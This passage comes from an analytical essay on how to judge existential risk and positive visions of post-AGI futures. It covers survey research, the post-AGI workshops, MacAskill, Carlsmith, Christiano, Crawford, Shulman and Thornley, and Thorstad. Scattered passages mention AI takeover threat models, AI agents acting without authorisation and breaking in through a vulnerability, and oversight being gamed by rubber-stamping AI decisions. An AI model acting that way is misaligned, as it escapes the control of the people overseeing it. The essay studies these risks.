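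Survivor bias also barely distorts the estimate of how often good futures go undescribed, because that estimate concerns only cases that turned out well, which survivors can study. The bias does affect the other half of the comparison, how often doomed civilisations fail to describe a good future.

### Experiments on imagining a country's future

People may also find it hard to describe good futures because of the way they think. In *Staying positive in a dystopian future* (2018), Shrikanth and colleagues tested how easily good and bad events came to mind for 691 people in the United States and Canada. Participants listed things that excited or worried them about their own future and their country's, for the next week, the next year, and five to ten years ahead. On average, they listed more exciting than worrying things for themselves, but the reverse for their country.

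Peña and Rajaram, in *Do Emotional and Social Primers Change the Pessimism in Collective Future Thinking?*, cite an effect size of d = 0.44 for the negative bias about the country, an average difference of 0.44 standard deviations, which psychologists would usually call small to medium. They then repeated the task with American students. In their first experiment, 88 students either played a simple computer game or read neutral examples, then had five minutes to list their worries about the future of the United States and five to list what excited them.

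| What students did first | Worries (average) | Exciting things (average) | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played a game | 5.79 | 4.47 | 0.31 (not statistically significant) |
| Read neutral examples | 5.60 | 3.88 | 0.60 |

In three further experiments, the bias remained after students read positive or negative examples, even when they thought the examples came from their peers.

Other American studies have mostly found the same bias. In an experiment in *Implicit intertemporal trajectories in cognitive representations of the self and nation*, people produced more negative than positive events for both the country's past and its future. The gap was 1.06 events for the past and 1.89 for the future, which suggests that they saw the country as declining.

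The wording of the task may matter. *Valence-based biases in collective temporal thought* (Yao, Multhaup and Salter, 2025) reviews earlier work and mentions an exception by Topcu and Hirst, who asked Americans to list events from the next 1 to 50 years without asking for worries or hopes. They found no bias in either direction. Theirs is also one of the few studies to cover events more than fifteen years ahead.

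The bias isn't universal either. In *Chinese anticipate their country’s future to be as bright as their personal*, Wang, Mert and colleagues (2026) asked 226 students and 220 other adults in China to imagine events up to 10 to 15 years away. Each person imagined either their own future or their country's, so nobody compared the two. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the students rated events 10 to 15 years away at 5.36 for themselves and 5.67 for China. The other adults gave 5.74 and 5.79. Neither group showed a significant difference between personal and national events overall. Earlier researchers have suggested that strong national identity and positive news coverage may explain such optimism.

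In the West, the pattern may have more to do with closeness than with countries. *Collectives Closer to the Self Are Anticipated to Have a Brighter Future* (Berntsen and Rubin, 2024) reports that people expect better futures for groups they feel closer to. People might therefore be gloomiest about humanity in a thousand years, which is about as remote from anyone as a group can be, but none of these experiments tested that.

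People are pessimistic about past moral change too. In *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), the psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert examined 177 survey questions asked of more than 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of them, most people said that morality had declined. Yet in surveys about how kind or honest others were at the time, people's answers hardly changed from decade to decade. People seem to perceive a decline that their own reports don't show. That is a good reason to doubt predictions that extend this perceived decline into the future, though it doesn't show that values won't get worse.

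None of these studies comes close to testing whether people could describe a good future for humanity. Counting the events that come to mind in a few minutes measures what is easiest to think of, not what people believe will happen. Someone might list six worries and three hopes and still be confident that things will turn out well. The results also don't show that the worriers are wrong, since a country may have more to fear than to look forward to. The American students leaned mildly toward bad events, but they still thought of about four exciting things each. However, listing four pleasant events is much easier than explaining how a whole society prospers for centuries.

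### Does fear fill the gaps in knowledge?

In 2023 the economist Robin Hanson applied a similar idea to AI. He argued that the fear of AI is partly prejudice against minds made of metal and partly fear of change, which grows when people know less. Because the fears are so varied, anyone who tries to answer them has to discuss many scenarios.

Hanson also had an argument against one specific scenario, in which an AI system suddenly finds a way to improve itself far faster than before, becomes an independent agent, and acquires very different goals. He gave this a probability of much less than 1%, because it combines several things that are rare in the history of technology. Advances are seldom so sudden, so broad in their effects or so easy for one project to keep secret. He also doubted that owners who tested and monitored a profitable system would fail to notice such a change. This is an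 argument about the steps of a pathway, and it would be just as good if nobody were afraid. (One reply is that the dangerous cases may need no sudden leap. A government could order a capable system to damage an enemy's infrastructure during a crisis, and it might follow the order too literally.)

The claim that ignorance causes fear is weaker evidence. If ignorance makes people afraid whether or not there is danger, their fear is evidence of neither danger nor safety. People were right to fear nuclear weapons in 1961, although most knew very little physics. Hope can also fill gaps in knowledge, as it did for the enthusiasts who expected nanotechnology to cure major diseases.

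If ignorance were the main cause of the fear, the people who know most about AI should fear it least. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction before 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. This is only weak evidence against Hanson's explanation, because people who already fear AI are more likely to become experts on its dangers.

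## What attempts to describe a good future have found

An organised search for good futures after AGI began recently. On 14 July 2025, Duvenaud, Kulveit and two colleagues held a one-day workshop alongside a large machine-learning conference. In their announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, they hoped to learn which good outcomes would be stable, "if any". An outcome is stable if it tends to last once people reach it, because nobody able to upset it would gain by doing so.

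### Three workshops

Thirteen people spoke in July, and several made proposals. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, expected future beings to differ enormously in intelligence and power, and suggested the strong might treat the weak as parents treat their children. Jacob Steinhardt, who runs the non-profit AI research lab Transluce, wanted to fill the internet with examples of AI systems behaving well so later systems would learn from them. Aviv Ovadya proposed giving citizens AI delegates to strengthen democracy. Beatrice Erkers described two near-term scenarios, one in which people agree to limit AI systems that act by themselves and one in which many groups develop technology independently.

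After the workshop, Duvenaud wrote in *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory" that respects human interests after AGI, but that it isn't obvious we are doomed. It still seemed to him that the best plan was to ask AI what to do and hope that property rights hold.

Duvenaud's verdict is worth taking seriously, since few people have followed these discussions as closely. But the workshop was a limited search for good futures. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, the talks lasted about two hours in total, and ten of the thirteen took eight minutes or less. Several speakers discussed dangers instead of good outcomes. Duvenaud also regretted that he and the other organisers hadn't asked for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones. Most of the speakers therefore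 didn't try to describe a detailed trajectory. Duvenaud also wasn't a neutral judge, because he had hoped the workshop would make more people realise that nobody had a plan.

The organisers held a second workshop in San Diego that December. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance* gave a draft programme that included the economist Anton Korinek on the economics of transformative AI and the AI researcher Beren Millidge on when competition leads to values that people would recognise. One participant reported that nobody had good answers to how the world could be nice for humans after AGI, but that people had begun to agree on useful ways to approach the question. Another said there had been little technical discussion of economics and politics, mainly because it is nobody's job to think about them.

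*Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announces a two-day workshop in Berkeley in May 2026 and asks what good stable states people might hope to reach. The announced speakers included the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future", and Seb Krier, whose topic was using AI to strike bargains between very large numbers of people.

The three workshops took four days in total, and some people were involved in more than one. Even if you count them as three independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success if a good future is coming, there is an 86% chance that all three would fail. By the likelihood test, their failure could raise a 40% estimate of a bad future to no more than about 44%.

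### Five kinds of positive vision

People have also written about good futures outside these workshops. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* (2026) sorts much of this writing into five overlapping groups:

| Vision | Idea | Main assumptions | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | AI makes people so rich that cooperating pays better than fighting, and helps them make deals | No one gains decisive power first; defence is cheaper than attack | People may scramble for power before the riches arrive |
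| Liberal pluralism | Groups live by their own values, and anyone can leave | People can still leave when others are far more powerful | Someone must enforce the right to leave, and nobody can leave the enforcer |
| Waypoints | People put off permanent choices until they understand more | Waiting is worth the cost, and reflection makes progress | Making the world safe enough to wait may require permanent choices |
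| Cosmic bargains | Humans keep a limited share of the universe, and AI systems take the rest | AI systems have a reason to offer a deal and keep it | Humans may have nothing to bargain with |
| Preference extrapolation | AI works out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer | AI can do this without distorting what people want | Nobody can easily check the answer |

The abundance vision depends on people valuing further gains less as they get richer. Suppose a country values its own territory at 100 and would value adding its neighbour's at only 5. If it had a 90% chance of winning a war for that territory and would lose everything otherwise, the expected value of fighting would be 0.9 × 105, or 94.5, so it would do better to stay at peace. If it valued the neighbour's territory at 100 too, fighting would be worth 180, and it would do better to go to war. Abundance therefore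 does little to restrain anyone whose desire for more doesn't weaken as they get richer. It also can't give everyone higher status than everyone else.

Cosmic bargains have a different problem. People have little reason to trust an AI system's promise unless they can tell what it intends. But if they could tell well enough to trust it, they could probably have built a system that shared their aims, and they wouldn't need the bargain.

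Preference extrapolation comes in two versions. In AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, a single system looks for wishes that humanity as a whole would share after reflection, and stops if it finds none. In the other, each person has an AI agent that works out their wishes and negotiates with the other agents. This version keeps anyone from controlling everyone's values, but it can't catch a moral mistake that everyone is making.

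The visions can be combined. For example, abundance could make it easier for groups with different values to live side by side, and a period of reflection could end in a bargain with AI systems. But a common weakness is that most of them describe a world after the dangerous changes are over and say little about how people get through them. During that period, AI would be improving quickly, it would be unsettled who holds power, and the institutions meant to keep the peace wouldn't be ready.

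The survey covers many more ideas than the workshops, but it draws almost entirely on AI safety, effective altruism, the related rationalist movement and analytic philosophy. The writers it covers may therefore share blind spots, so their failures to describe a good future can't be treated as independent. Its author suggests looking next at religious thought and non-Western philosophy. The survey also leaves out visions in which humanity hands the future to AI successors, because people disagree about whether that would be good.

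### A missing goal, end state or route

People who say there is no positive vision may mean any of three things, each with different implications: that nobody agrees on a goal, that nobody has found a good arrangement that would last, or that nobody knows how to get there.

Disagreement about the goal is weak evidence of danger. Neighbours can have very different ideas of a good life and still live together peacefully. According to the survey, people agree more easily on what counts as a disaster than on what counts as flourishing, but that would presumably be true whether or not a disaster was coming. Disagreement becomes dangerous if one group gains the power to impose its goal on everyone else.

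Failing to find a good arrangement that could last is a much weaker reason for pessimism than showing that none exists would be. A good future could consist of many temporary arrangements, as long as people replaced each one before it failed, just as people might keep reducing the danger of nuclear war without ever eliminating it.

Duvenaud complained about the lack of a route to a good future, which is also the most common gap in the survey. Crookes's forecast about nitrogen showed that people can know what they need years before anyone finds a way to get it. A missing route is therefore weak evidence that no route exists, though it is still worrying when people may have little time to find one.

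### Why a good future could fall far short of the best

Some arguments for expecting a disappointing future don't depend on anyone's failure to imagine a better one. The philosopher William MacAskill gives one in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay from *Better Futures* (2025) that he wrote with Fin Moorhouse. They call a future a eutopia if it is at least 90% as good as the best one humanity could feasibly reach, and mostly great if it is at least half as good. They measure this with gambles, so a future is half as good as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction.

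MacAskill and Moorhouse then describe a future most people would welcome. A hundred billion people live happily and do almost anything they like without harming others. There is no war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this world might lose most of the value it could have had. If a larger population of happy people is better, a civilisation that stayed near the Earth might achieve only a tiny fraction of the possible value. If digital minds have feelings, people might own billions of them and treat them badly. If society gave those minds the vote instead, they could soon outnumber humans and take control of the government, which would be a disaster on views that give special importance to human values.

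The inhabitants might not notice any of these flaws. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that most people since farming began have lived in societies with practices such as slavery or the subjugation of women, and that it often wasn't obvious at the time, even to the victims, that these practices were wrong.

A single flaw can do this much damage if the value of a future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. If there are five factors and each reaches 80% of its ideal level, the future is worth

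0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about a third of the best. To reach half, each factor would have to average about 87%, and for a eutopia about 98%. In the essay's own simplified model, each of five factors is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth only about 3%, and three-quarters of futures are worth less than 3.4%.

If the factors added up instead, five scores of 80% would give 80%. Multiplication seems right for some combinations, since a lot of freedom may be worth little to someone in constant agony. It is less convincing for others. A happy, free society with too little diversity seems to have lost some of its value, but perhaps not nearly all of it.

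The factors may also be linked, and treating them as independent can mislead here just as it does for steps towards a catastrophe. Suppose there is an even chance that a society is wise enough to get all five factors completely right, and that otherwise each reaches only 60%. Each factor still averages 80%, but the expected value of the future is about 54% of the best, instead of the 33% it would be if the factors were independent. MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe what happens if nobody makes a serious effort to find and reach the best outcomes. Forethought's companion essay, *Convergence and Compromise*, discusses whether people would make that effort and succeed.

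A future can fall far short of the best possible one without being a catastrophe. A future with 33% of the best possible value could be far better than the present, and MacAskill says that such worlds could be truly wonderful. He roughly estimates that humanity has more than an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that if it does, the future will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. At 80% and 10%, making the futures in which humanity survives as good as possible would gain 0.8 × 0.9, or 72% of the best possible value. Guaranteeing survival without improving those futures would gain only 0.2 × 0.1, or 2%.

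Greaves's definition distinguishes an existential catastrophe from a future that falls short of the best, because it compares the value people could expect before an event with what they can expect afterwards. If people could already expect only 33% of the value of the best future, getting 33% isn't a loss. Bostrom's category of flawed realisation is loose enough to include a permanent shortfall of this size, so using it here would classify many of the futures people hope for as existential catastrophes.

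### Can good values survive competition?

In the workshop's opening talk, Carlsmith asked whether agents with good values would eventually lose to agents that care only about power, a question closer to catastrophe. *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* is a longer version of the talk.

Carlsmith accepts that human workers won't be able to compete with advanced AI in the long run. But human values might still shape the future. If you hire a guard to protect your children, the guard does the work, but it serves your values and benefits your children. AI systems could similarly do nearly all the work on people's behalf, if people can solve the technical problem of getting AI to pursue the right aims. He assumes they solve it and asks what could still go wrong.

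One danger is competition that harms everyone who takes part. Two countries in an arms race may both wish they had spent the money on something else. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about such cases, because every side would gain from an agreement and better technology might make agreements easier to enforce.

A harder problem arises when one side likes the race. Christiano had suggested that good agents should be able to copy any winning strategy, which is called the strategy-stealing assumption. Someone who wants a universe of happy people and someone who wants a universe of paperclips would both begin by gathering resources, and would differ only in how they later used them. Carlsmith's counterexample is an imaginary civilisation of "locusts", which want only to grow and consume as fast as possible. They might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy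 for something else couldn't copy them without giving that up, and the locusts would have no interest in a deal to slow down.

Even a small growth advantage could be decisive if it lasted. Suppose two civilisations start out equal, and one grows by 11% in each period while the other grows by 10% because it spends some of its resources on art and leisure. After 100 periods the faster one controls 71% of the total, and after 500 it controls 99%.

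Good agents might have other disadvantages. They may refuse to lie or exploit people, have to protect fragile human bodies, and spend resources making sure their descendants share their values. A civilisation that didn't care about these things could spend everything on growth.

The obvious defence is to stop anyone from creating locusts, or to limit how fast anyone can expand. Carlsmith finds this frightening too, because an authority strong enough to do it could become a tyranny or end growth and discovery. He compares such an authority to Cronus, who in Greek myth ate his children so that none of them could overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures would need some such limits.

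This is a better reason for pessimism than the lack of a vision of a good future, because it has a specific mechanism. But its essential steps are assumptions. No locust civilisation exists, and nobody knows whether wasting resources would bring a lasting advantage. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, slower civilisations could keep what they had.

Carlsmith also doubts that a locust world would be completely worthless. Locusts would need great intelligence to build spaceships and outwit their rivals, and beings that intelligent might be conscious. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. This is only a personal judgement, but it suggests that someone can accept the mechanism without expecting disaster.

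### A dispute about competing states

Competition could also threaten people's welfare much sooner. At the July workshop, the political scientist Morgan MacInnes presented work with Allan Dafoe on how new technology can make governments treat their citizens worse. *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025* (Schaeffer, 2025) records their argument that a society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes with other societies. Over time, competition therefore selects some institutions over others. If competition is strong enough and a harmless-looking technology gives an advantage to institutions that limit welfare, those institutions will tend to spread.

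Farming may be an example. Early farmers were often less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and farmers displaced many of the hunter-gatherers. With advanced AI, the fear is that a state could gain an advantage by spending less on its people and more on machines.

Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied in the next talk. He used evolutionary game theory to argue that a world with only two states has an equilibrium in which both maintain their citizens' welfare.

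A simpler game shows how this can happen. Suppose two states each gain 3 points a year while both maintain welfare. If one cuts welfare to build up its army, it gains 5 in the first year, but the other state then does the same, and both gain only 1 a year from then on. Over three years, cutting welfare brings 5 + 1 + 1, or 7, while maintaining it brings 9. A government that looks three years ahead and expects its rival to respond will maintain welfare.

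That answers a claim that competition must always destroy welfare, but it doesn't show that states will avoid the danger. In the same game, two states that have already cut welfare can get stuck, because neither gains by restoring it alone. The first year's advantage might also be enough to win a war before the other state can respond. And the world has more than two states, although a race between the United States and China might come close to Patell's case.

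MacInnes and Patell disagreed about the conditions under which competition harms people, which researchers can investigate, for example by studying how quickly states notice and respond to their rivals' actions. Schaeffer was less impressed with the original argument and wondered in his notes whether MacInnes's talk was "full of platitudes" or "clearly wrong".

### Christiano's reason for hope

Optimists often say that the future should go well because people aim at good outcomes much more often than at bad ones. Christiano's *Why might the future be good?* (2013) made the more specific claim that natural selection favours patience. Patient investors save more and end up wealthier. People who care what government will look like in a hundred years use their influence to shape it, while others try to win today's disputes. He argued that the people who care today about what happens in a thousand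 years will have the most influence then.

This argument relies on the same compounding that makes locusts dangerous, but Christiano thinks it will usually favour better values. Few people want much of civilisation's wealth for themselves in a thousand years, so their hopes for the distant future tend to be generous. He expects most people's considered values to be fairly similar, and thinks they could bargain over the differences.

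He argued that evolution hasn't already produced a world of patient altruists because animals, including humans, follow short-term drives more than long-term plans, and because parents can't reliably pass on their values. Intelligent machines might follow long-term plans and reliably pass on their values, so selection could begin to act directly on long-term values.

Christiano's optimism is modest. He guessed that a future shaped by humanity's long-term values might be ten times worse than one shaped by his own, but probably not a thousand times worse. A future ten times worse would have about a tenth of the value he would consider ideal, close to MacAskill's estimate for the futures in which humanity survives. Someone can therefore expect the future to be good but to miss most of its potential value.

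Christiano's argument about a thousand years of patience is little help in judging the next thirty years. In the comments on his post, he accepted that values might change for the worse during the transition to machine intelligence. He thought people would probably manage that transition, but he wasn't 90% confident.

### Crawford's reply

In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Crawford (2024) breaks Christiano's argument into three claims and challenges each. The claims are that people who care about the far future will have the most influence over it, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that these people will succeed in making the future good.

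He uses a model from evolutionary game theory to study how groups grow. If xᵢ is the share of the population that belongs to group i, fᵢ is the rate at which that group spreads its values, and f̄ is the average rate for everyone, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄)

A group's share therefore grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If the population consists only of far-sighted altruists and people who care about the short term, and the altruists always spread faster, they eventually make up almost all of it, as Christiano's argument requires.

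But fanatics can care about the far future too. Nazis and religious extremists have had long-term plans, and most people would hate to live in the worlds they wanted. In one example, Crawford starts with 1% altruists, 0.2% fanatics and 98.8% people with short-term aims, and gives them growth rates of 1.5, 1.8 and 1 respectively. The altruists' share rises to just over 20% and then falls, because the fanatics grow faster.

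Crawford admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep up such a pace forever, and he gives an example that supports Christiano. Altruists begin with 5% of the population and spread at a steady rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups take turns spreading at a rate of 2 and otherwise spread at 0.8. At every step some fanatical group is growing faster than the altruists, but each one shrinks again when its turn ends, and the altruists come to outnumber them. So the result depends on whether fanatical movements tend to burn out, which can't be determined from the model.

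His other objections hold even without fanatics. People who worry about the far future may hesitate to do anything drastic because they know how badly it could go wrong. A leader who only wants to stay in office may not hesitate, and could change the world permanently without meaning to. Even if far-sighted altruists controlled everything, they could fail to give AI the right values, or could permanently commit the world to a value they would later reject.

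These are good reasons not to be confident in Christiano's conclusion, but they don't show that the future will be bad. Crawford concludes that people are deeply uncertain and have no principled way to put a precise probability on a good future. He comes closer to pessimism in a footnote, where he says there are many ways for the future to go badly and not so many for it to go well. But this again counts scenarios, which doesn't show how likely they are.

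### Good institutions without a described end state

Some optimists think people don't need to describe a good future before starting to build one. The founders of a university, for example, need rules that let researchers test ideas, argue with each other and correct mistakes, but they don't have to list what those researchers will discover in the next two hundred years.

In the survey, some visions describe a destination and others describe a process for producing good outcomes. Cosmic bargains are destinations, while liberal pluralism and waypoints are mostly processes. MacAskill's version of a waypoint is "viatopia", a state from which society can guide itself towards something near the best outcome, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought. He thinks it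 would be a great mistake to commit today to one picture of an ideal world.

This is a good answer to a critic who wants a full description of the year 3000. It also fits the historical evidence, since people have often improved their societies without knowing where the improvements would lead. But keeping many futures open may require a rule that nobody can impose a permanent order on everyone else, and that rule would itself have to be nearly permanent. The survey compares it to a constitution, which people can amend only with broad agreement. AI could make such a rule very hard to uphold if it made one group much more powerful than the courts and governments meant to restrain that group.

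To set up such a process, people would have to build strong institutions before AI made that hard, and keep power from becoming too concentrated in the meantime. The survey's author prefers liberal pluralism but would reconsider if technology that favours defence turned out to be impossible or didn't arrive in time. People can already look for evidence of this by checking whether new AI systems help defenders as much as they help attackers.

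## How the classification changes what to do

Two equally probable threats can call for different responses. If a threat has an identifiable pathway, people can try to block one of its steps. If nobody knows the steps, people usually do better to learn more before they spend heavily.

| Kind of threat | Suitable response | How the response can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near-term, with an identifiable pathway | Prevention aimed at particular steps | People block one route and leave others open, or the remedy adds a danger of its own |
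| Slow and already under way | Indicators, with actions agreed in advance | The warning comes too late, or nobody acts on it |
| Long-run and speculative | Research, and keeping options open | The research never produces anything usable, or people make large sacrifices for a guess |

Some threats need more than one of these responses, because the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. AI agents have already acted without authorisation, so companies can work on containing them now. Lasting control by AI is still an assumption, so it calls for controlled tests and an agreement on what to do if the results are bad.

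### Blocking steps, setting triggers and keeping options open

Shulman and Thornley give a hypothetical example in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered disease infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research might halve the first probability, and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens might halve the second. Either measure alone would cut the total risk by half a percentage point, but whichever came second would cut it by only a quarter of a point. A government that evaluates each measure as if it were the only one will therefore overestimate how much the measures reduce the risk together.

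People can also focus too much on preventing a repeat of the latest incident. For example, a company might fix the vulnerability its agents used to break in but leave others unfixed.

With a slow threat, people have to act before a crisis forces a decision. In the earlier example of ten power stations, the grid became unsafe at a load of 90 per station. If the load rises by 2 a year and a new station takes five years to build, the owners have to order it by the time the load reaches 80, when customers have not yet noticed a problem. If the true threshold might be 85, they should order it at 75.

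Nobody knows the equivalent threshold for labour's share of GDP, so any trigger based on it would be partly arbitrary. It is still worth agreeing in advance what number would lead to what action, and who would have to take it. Otherwise, when the number is reached, the people who would lose by acting can say it means something else. An indicator can also become useless once people have a reason to manipulate it. A company that had to keep humans in charge of 80% of its decisions could pay people to approve an AI's choices without reading them.

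For a speculative long-run threat, the most useful research could change its classification. For example, finding a mechanism that would make values permanently worse would give people something to watch for or prevent. Keeping options open means putting off permanent commitments, which does little harm when a decision can wait.

People can also prepare for threats they can't identify. Shulman and Thornley discuss refuges, well-equipped shelters from which a small group could rebuild civilisation. Many pathways end in a failure to recover, and refuges could help prevent that even if nobody knew how the catastrophe would begin. They would save few people alive today, so Shulman and Thornley would fund them only to the extent that citizens want to pay for them on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each per year, that would raise $1.65 billion annually.

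A government that gave overwhelming weight to future generations might go much further, paying scientists to stay out of any field that carried even a tiny risk or keeping whole colonies permanently cut off from the world. Shulman and Thornley expect voters to reject such policies, and think cheaper measures would achieve most of the reduction in risk anyway.

### A case that counts only people alive today

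People often defend spending on existential risk by pointing to the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Shulman and Thornley argue that governments don't need this argument. They use the cost-benefit test that American agencies already apply to road safety, and they count only American lives. By a global catastrophe they mean an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their calculation has six steps:

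1. **Risk.** They combine a 10% risk from AI over the next century, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. That makes 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade.
2. **Cost.** A set of measures against all three would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes vaccine research, wastewater monitoring, arms control and AI safety research.
3. **Effect.** The measures would lower the risk over the decade by 0.1 percentage points.
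4. **Lives.** A catastrophe that killed 5 billion of 9 billion people would kill five-ninths of Americans if everyone faced the same danger. Lowering its probability by 0.1 points would therefore save about 180,000 American lives on average.
5. **Value.** At $7 million a life, that is worth $1.27 trillion. This is the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, and it reflects what people will pay for safety. If 10,000 people each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they pay $7 million to prevent one death on average.
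6. **Discounting.** They assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit after ten years, and they discount the benefit by 7% a year:

$1.27 trillion / 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion

The benefit is well above the cost. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who were alive in 2025, so the measures would pass a cost-benefit test even if future generations didn't matter.

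Most of these inputs are cautious, but the answer depends heavily on the third step:

| Reduction in risk | Value of a life | Discount rate | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 points | $7 million | 7% | $129 billion |
| 0.1 points | $7 million | 7% | $646 billion |
| 0.1 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $1.6 trillion |
| 0.5 points | $11.8 million | 3% | $8 trillion |

Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 points is the better estimate, but they don't derive either figure. They ask readers to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. With the cautious inputs, the measures fail the test if the true reduction is below about 0.06 points.

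The 17% limits how much risk there is to remove, though it doesn't enter the final sum directly. The measures would have to eliminate only about a twentieth of the risk if it is 1.85% a decade, but half of it if it is 0.2%.

The AI figure is the weakest part of that total. It is Ord's estimate of the risk of an existential catastrophe, which could be a permanent loss of control that leaves most people alive. Shulman and Thornley treat all of it as the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. Without AI, the total risk over the century would be about 8%. Shulman and Thornley also spread the risk evenly across the decades, though they mention that much of the risk from AI and pandemics may come later.

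A package can pass the test even if some of its parts would fail alone, so it helps to assess each part separately. The pandemic measures have the best support. One estimate puts the cost of COVID-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have happened about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth paying up to $32 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley say their pandemic measures would cost less than that. This part of their case doesn't depend on forecasting an unprecedented event, so even someone who dismisses every estimate of extinction risk could accept it.

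### Thorstad's model of the long-run future

Some philosophers claim that reducing existential risk is worth astronomically more than solving other problems because humanity's future could be very long. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that this claim is hard to reconcile with the belief that the risk is high.

In his simplest model, every century of human life is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. Humanity has a 1 − r chance of getting through this century, a (1 − r)² chance of getting through the next as well, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

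v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + ... = v(1 − r)/r

With r at one sixth, Ord's estimate for this century, the future is worth 5v. If people removed all the risk from this century but none from later ones, the future would be worth 6v. They would gain only v, the value of one century, because their descendants would still face a one in six chance of extinction in the next century. If r is 0.1%, the value rises from 999v to 1,000v, so the gain is also v.

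A century of human life is worth a great deal, but removing a trillionth of this century's risk would gain only a trillionth of that value. Thorstad points out that lifting several people out of poverty might do more good.

Pessimism about risk lowers the value of an action that removes a fixed number of percentage points. Cutting the risk from 20% to 19% is worth 0.05v, but cutting it from 2% to 1% is worth 0.5v, because people who survive in a safer world can expect to last longer. Assuming that life keeps improving doesn't help much. If each century were better than the last by a further v, removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 0.5v at a constant risk of 20% and 50v at a constant risk of 0.2%.

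Vast stakes return if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is one in six this century and 0.1% in every later one. The future is then worth about 833v, and removing this century's risk would raise it to 1,000v, a gain of 167v. Thorstad calculates what people would gain by removing a tenth of this century's risk, if the risk is 20% a century until the dangerous period ends:

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
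|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 27v | 0.1v |

He compares this to someone who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense to spend a great deal on getting through it. If it lasts all year, they will almost certainly die anyway, and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

The case for vast stakes therefore depends on the risk falling far fairly soon and staying low for thousands of centuries. This is a long-run claim, and Thorstad finds the usual arguments for it weak. Some writers expect humanity to become wiser, but they don't explain how that would make people so much safer. Others hope that settling space will protect humanity. That would help against asteroids, but Ord puts the total natural risk this century at only 1 in 10,000, and a hostile AI or an engineered disease might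 reach Mars too.

The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a more precise argument. In his model, people gain less from extra consumption as they grow richer, so they spend more on safety and the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas most people who worry about extinction blame new technology. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which those same people dispute.

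Defenders of vast stakes reply that there only needs to be some chance that the danger is temporary. Suppose you give a 1% chance to the best case in Thorstad's table, where an action is worth 160v, and a 99% chance to his simplest model, where the same action is worth 0.1v. The action's expected value is then about 1.7v, seventeen times its value in the simplest model. A 1% chance is also far larger than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging.

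*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a critique of Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to call humanity's survival for a billion years either very likely or very unlikely. In Thorstad's simplest model, surviving that long is practically impossible, since even a constant risk of 0.01% a century would almost certainly end humanity much sooner. The critique also cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who suggested that the Stern Review's figure of 0.1% a year was at least ten times too high. If Ng is right, lowering this century's risk by a given number of percentage points is worth about ten times as much. But that is consistent with Thorstad's main point that the case for reducing risk is stronger for people who think the world is fairly safe.

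Thorstad also leaves out the argument that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other risk. Such an authority could also become a permanent dictatorship.

The replies show that nobody should be certain the stakes are small. But nearly all the value in the 1% example comes from a scenario in which people stay safe for thousands of centuries, and there is very little evidence for that scenario. The danger to people alive today gives a government a better reason to act, and Thorstad's argument does little to weaken the case for measures whose benefits to those people justify their cost.

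### Acting now or waiting

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, from September 2019, Hanson said it was too early to put much effort into the dangers of AI. He accepted that AI would deserve a lot of attention at some point, but argued that people would understand the problem better once they had concrete systems to study, and would have more resources if they saved them until then. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They would not have known where to start, and training generations of experts would have been a waste.

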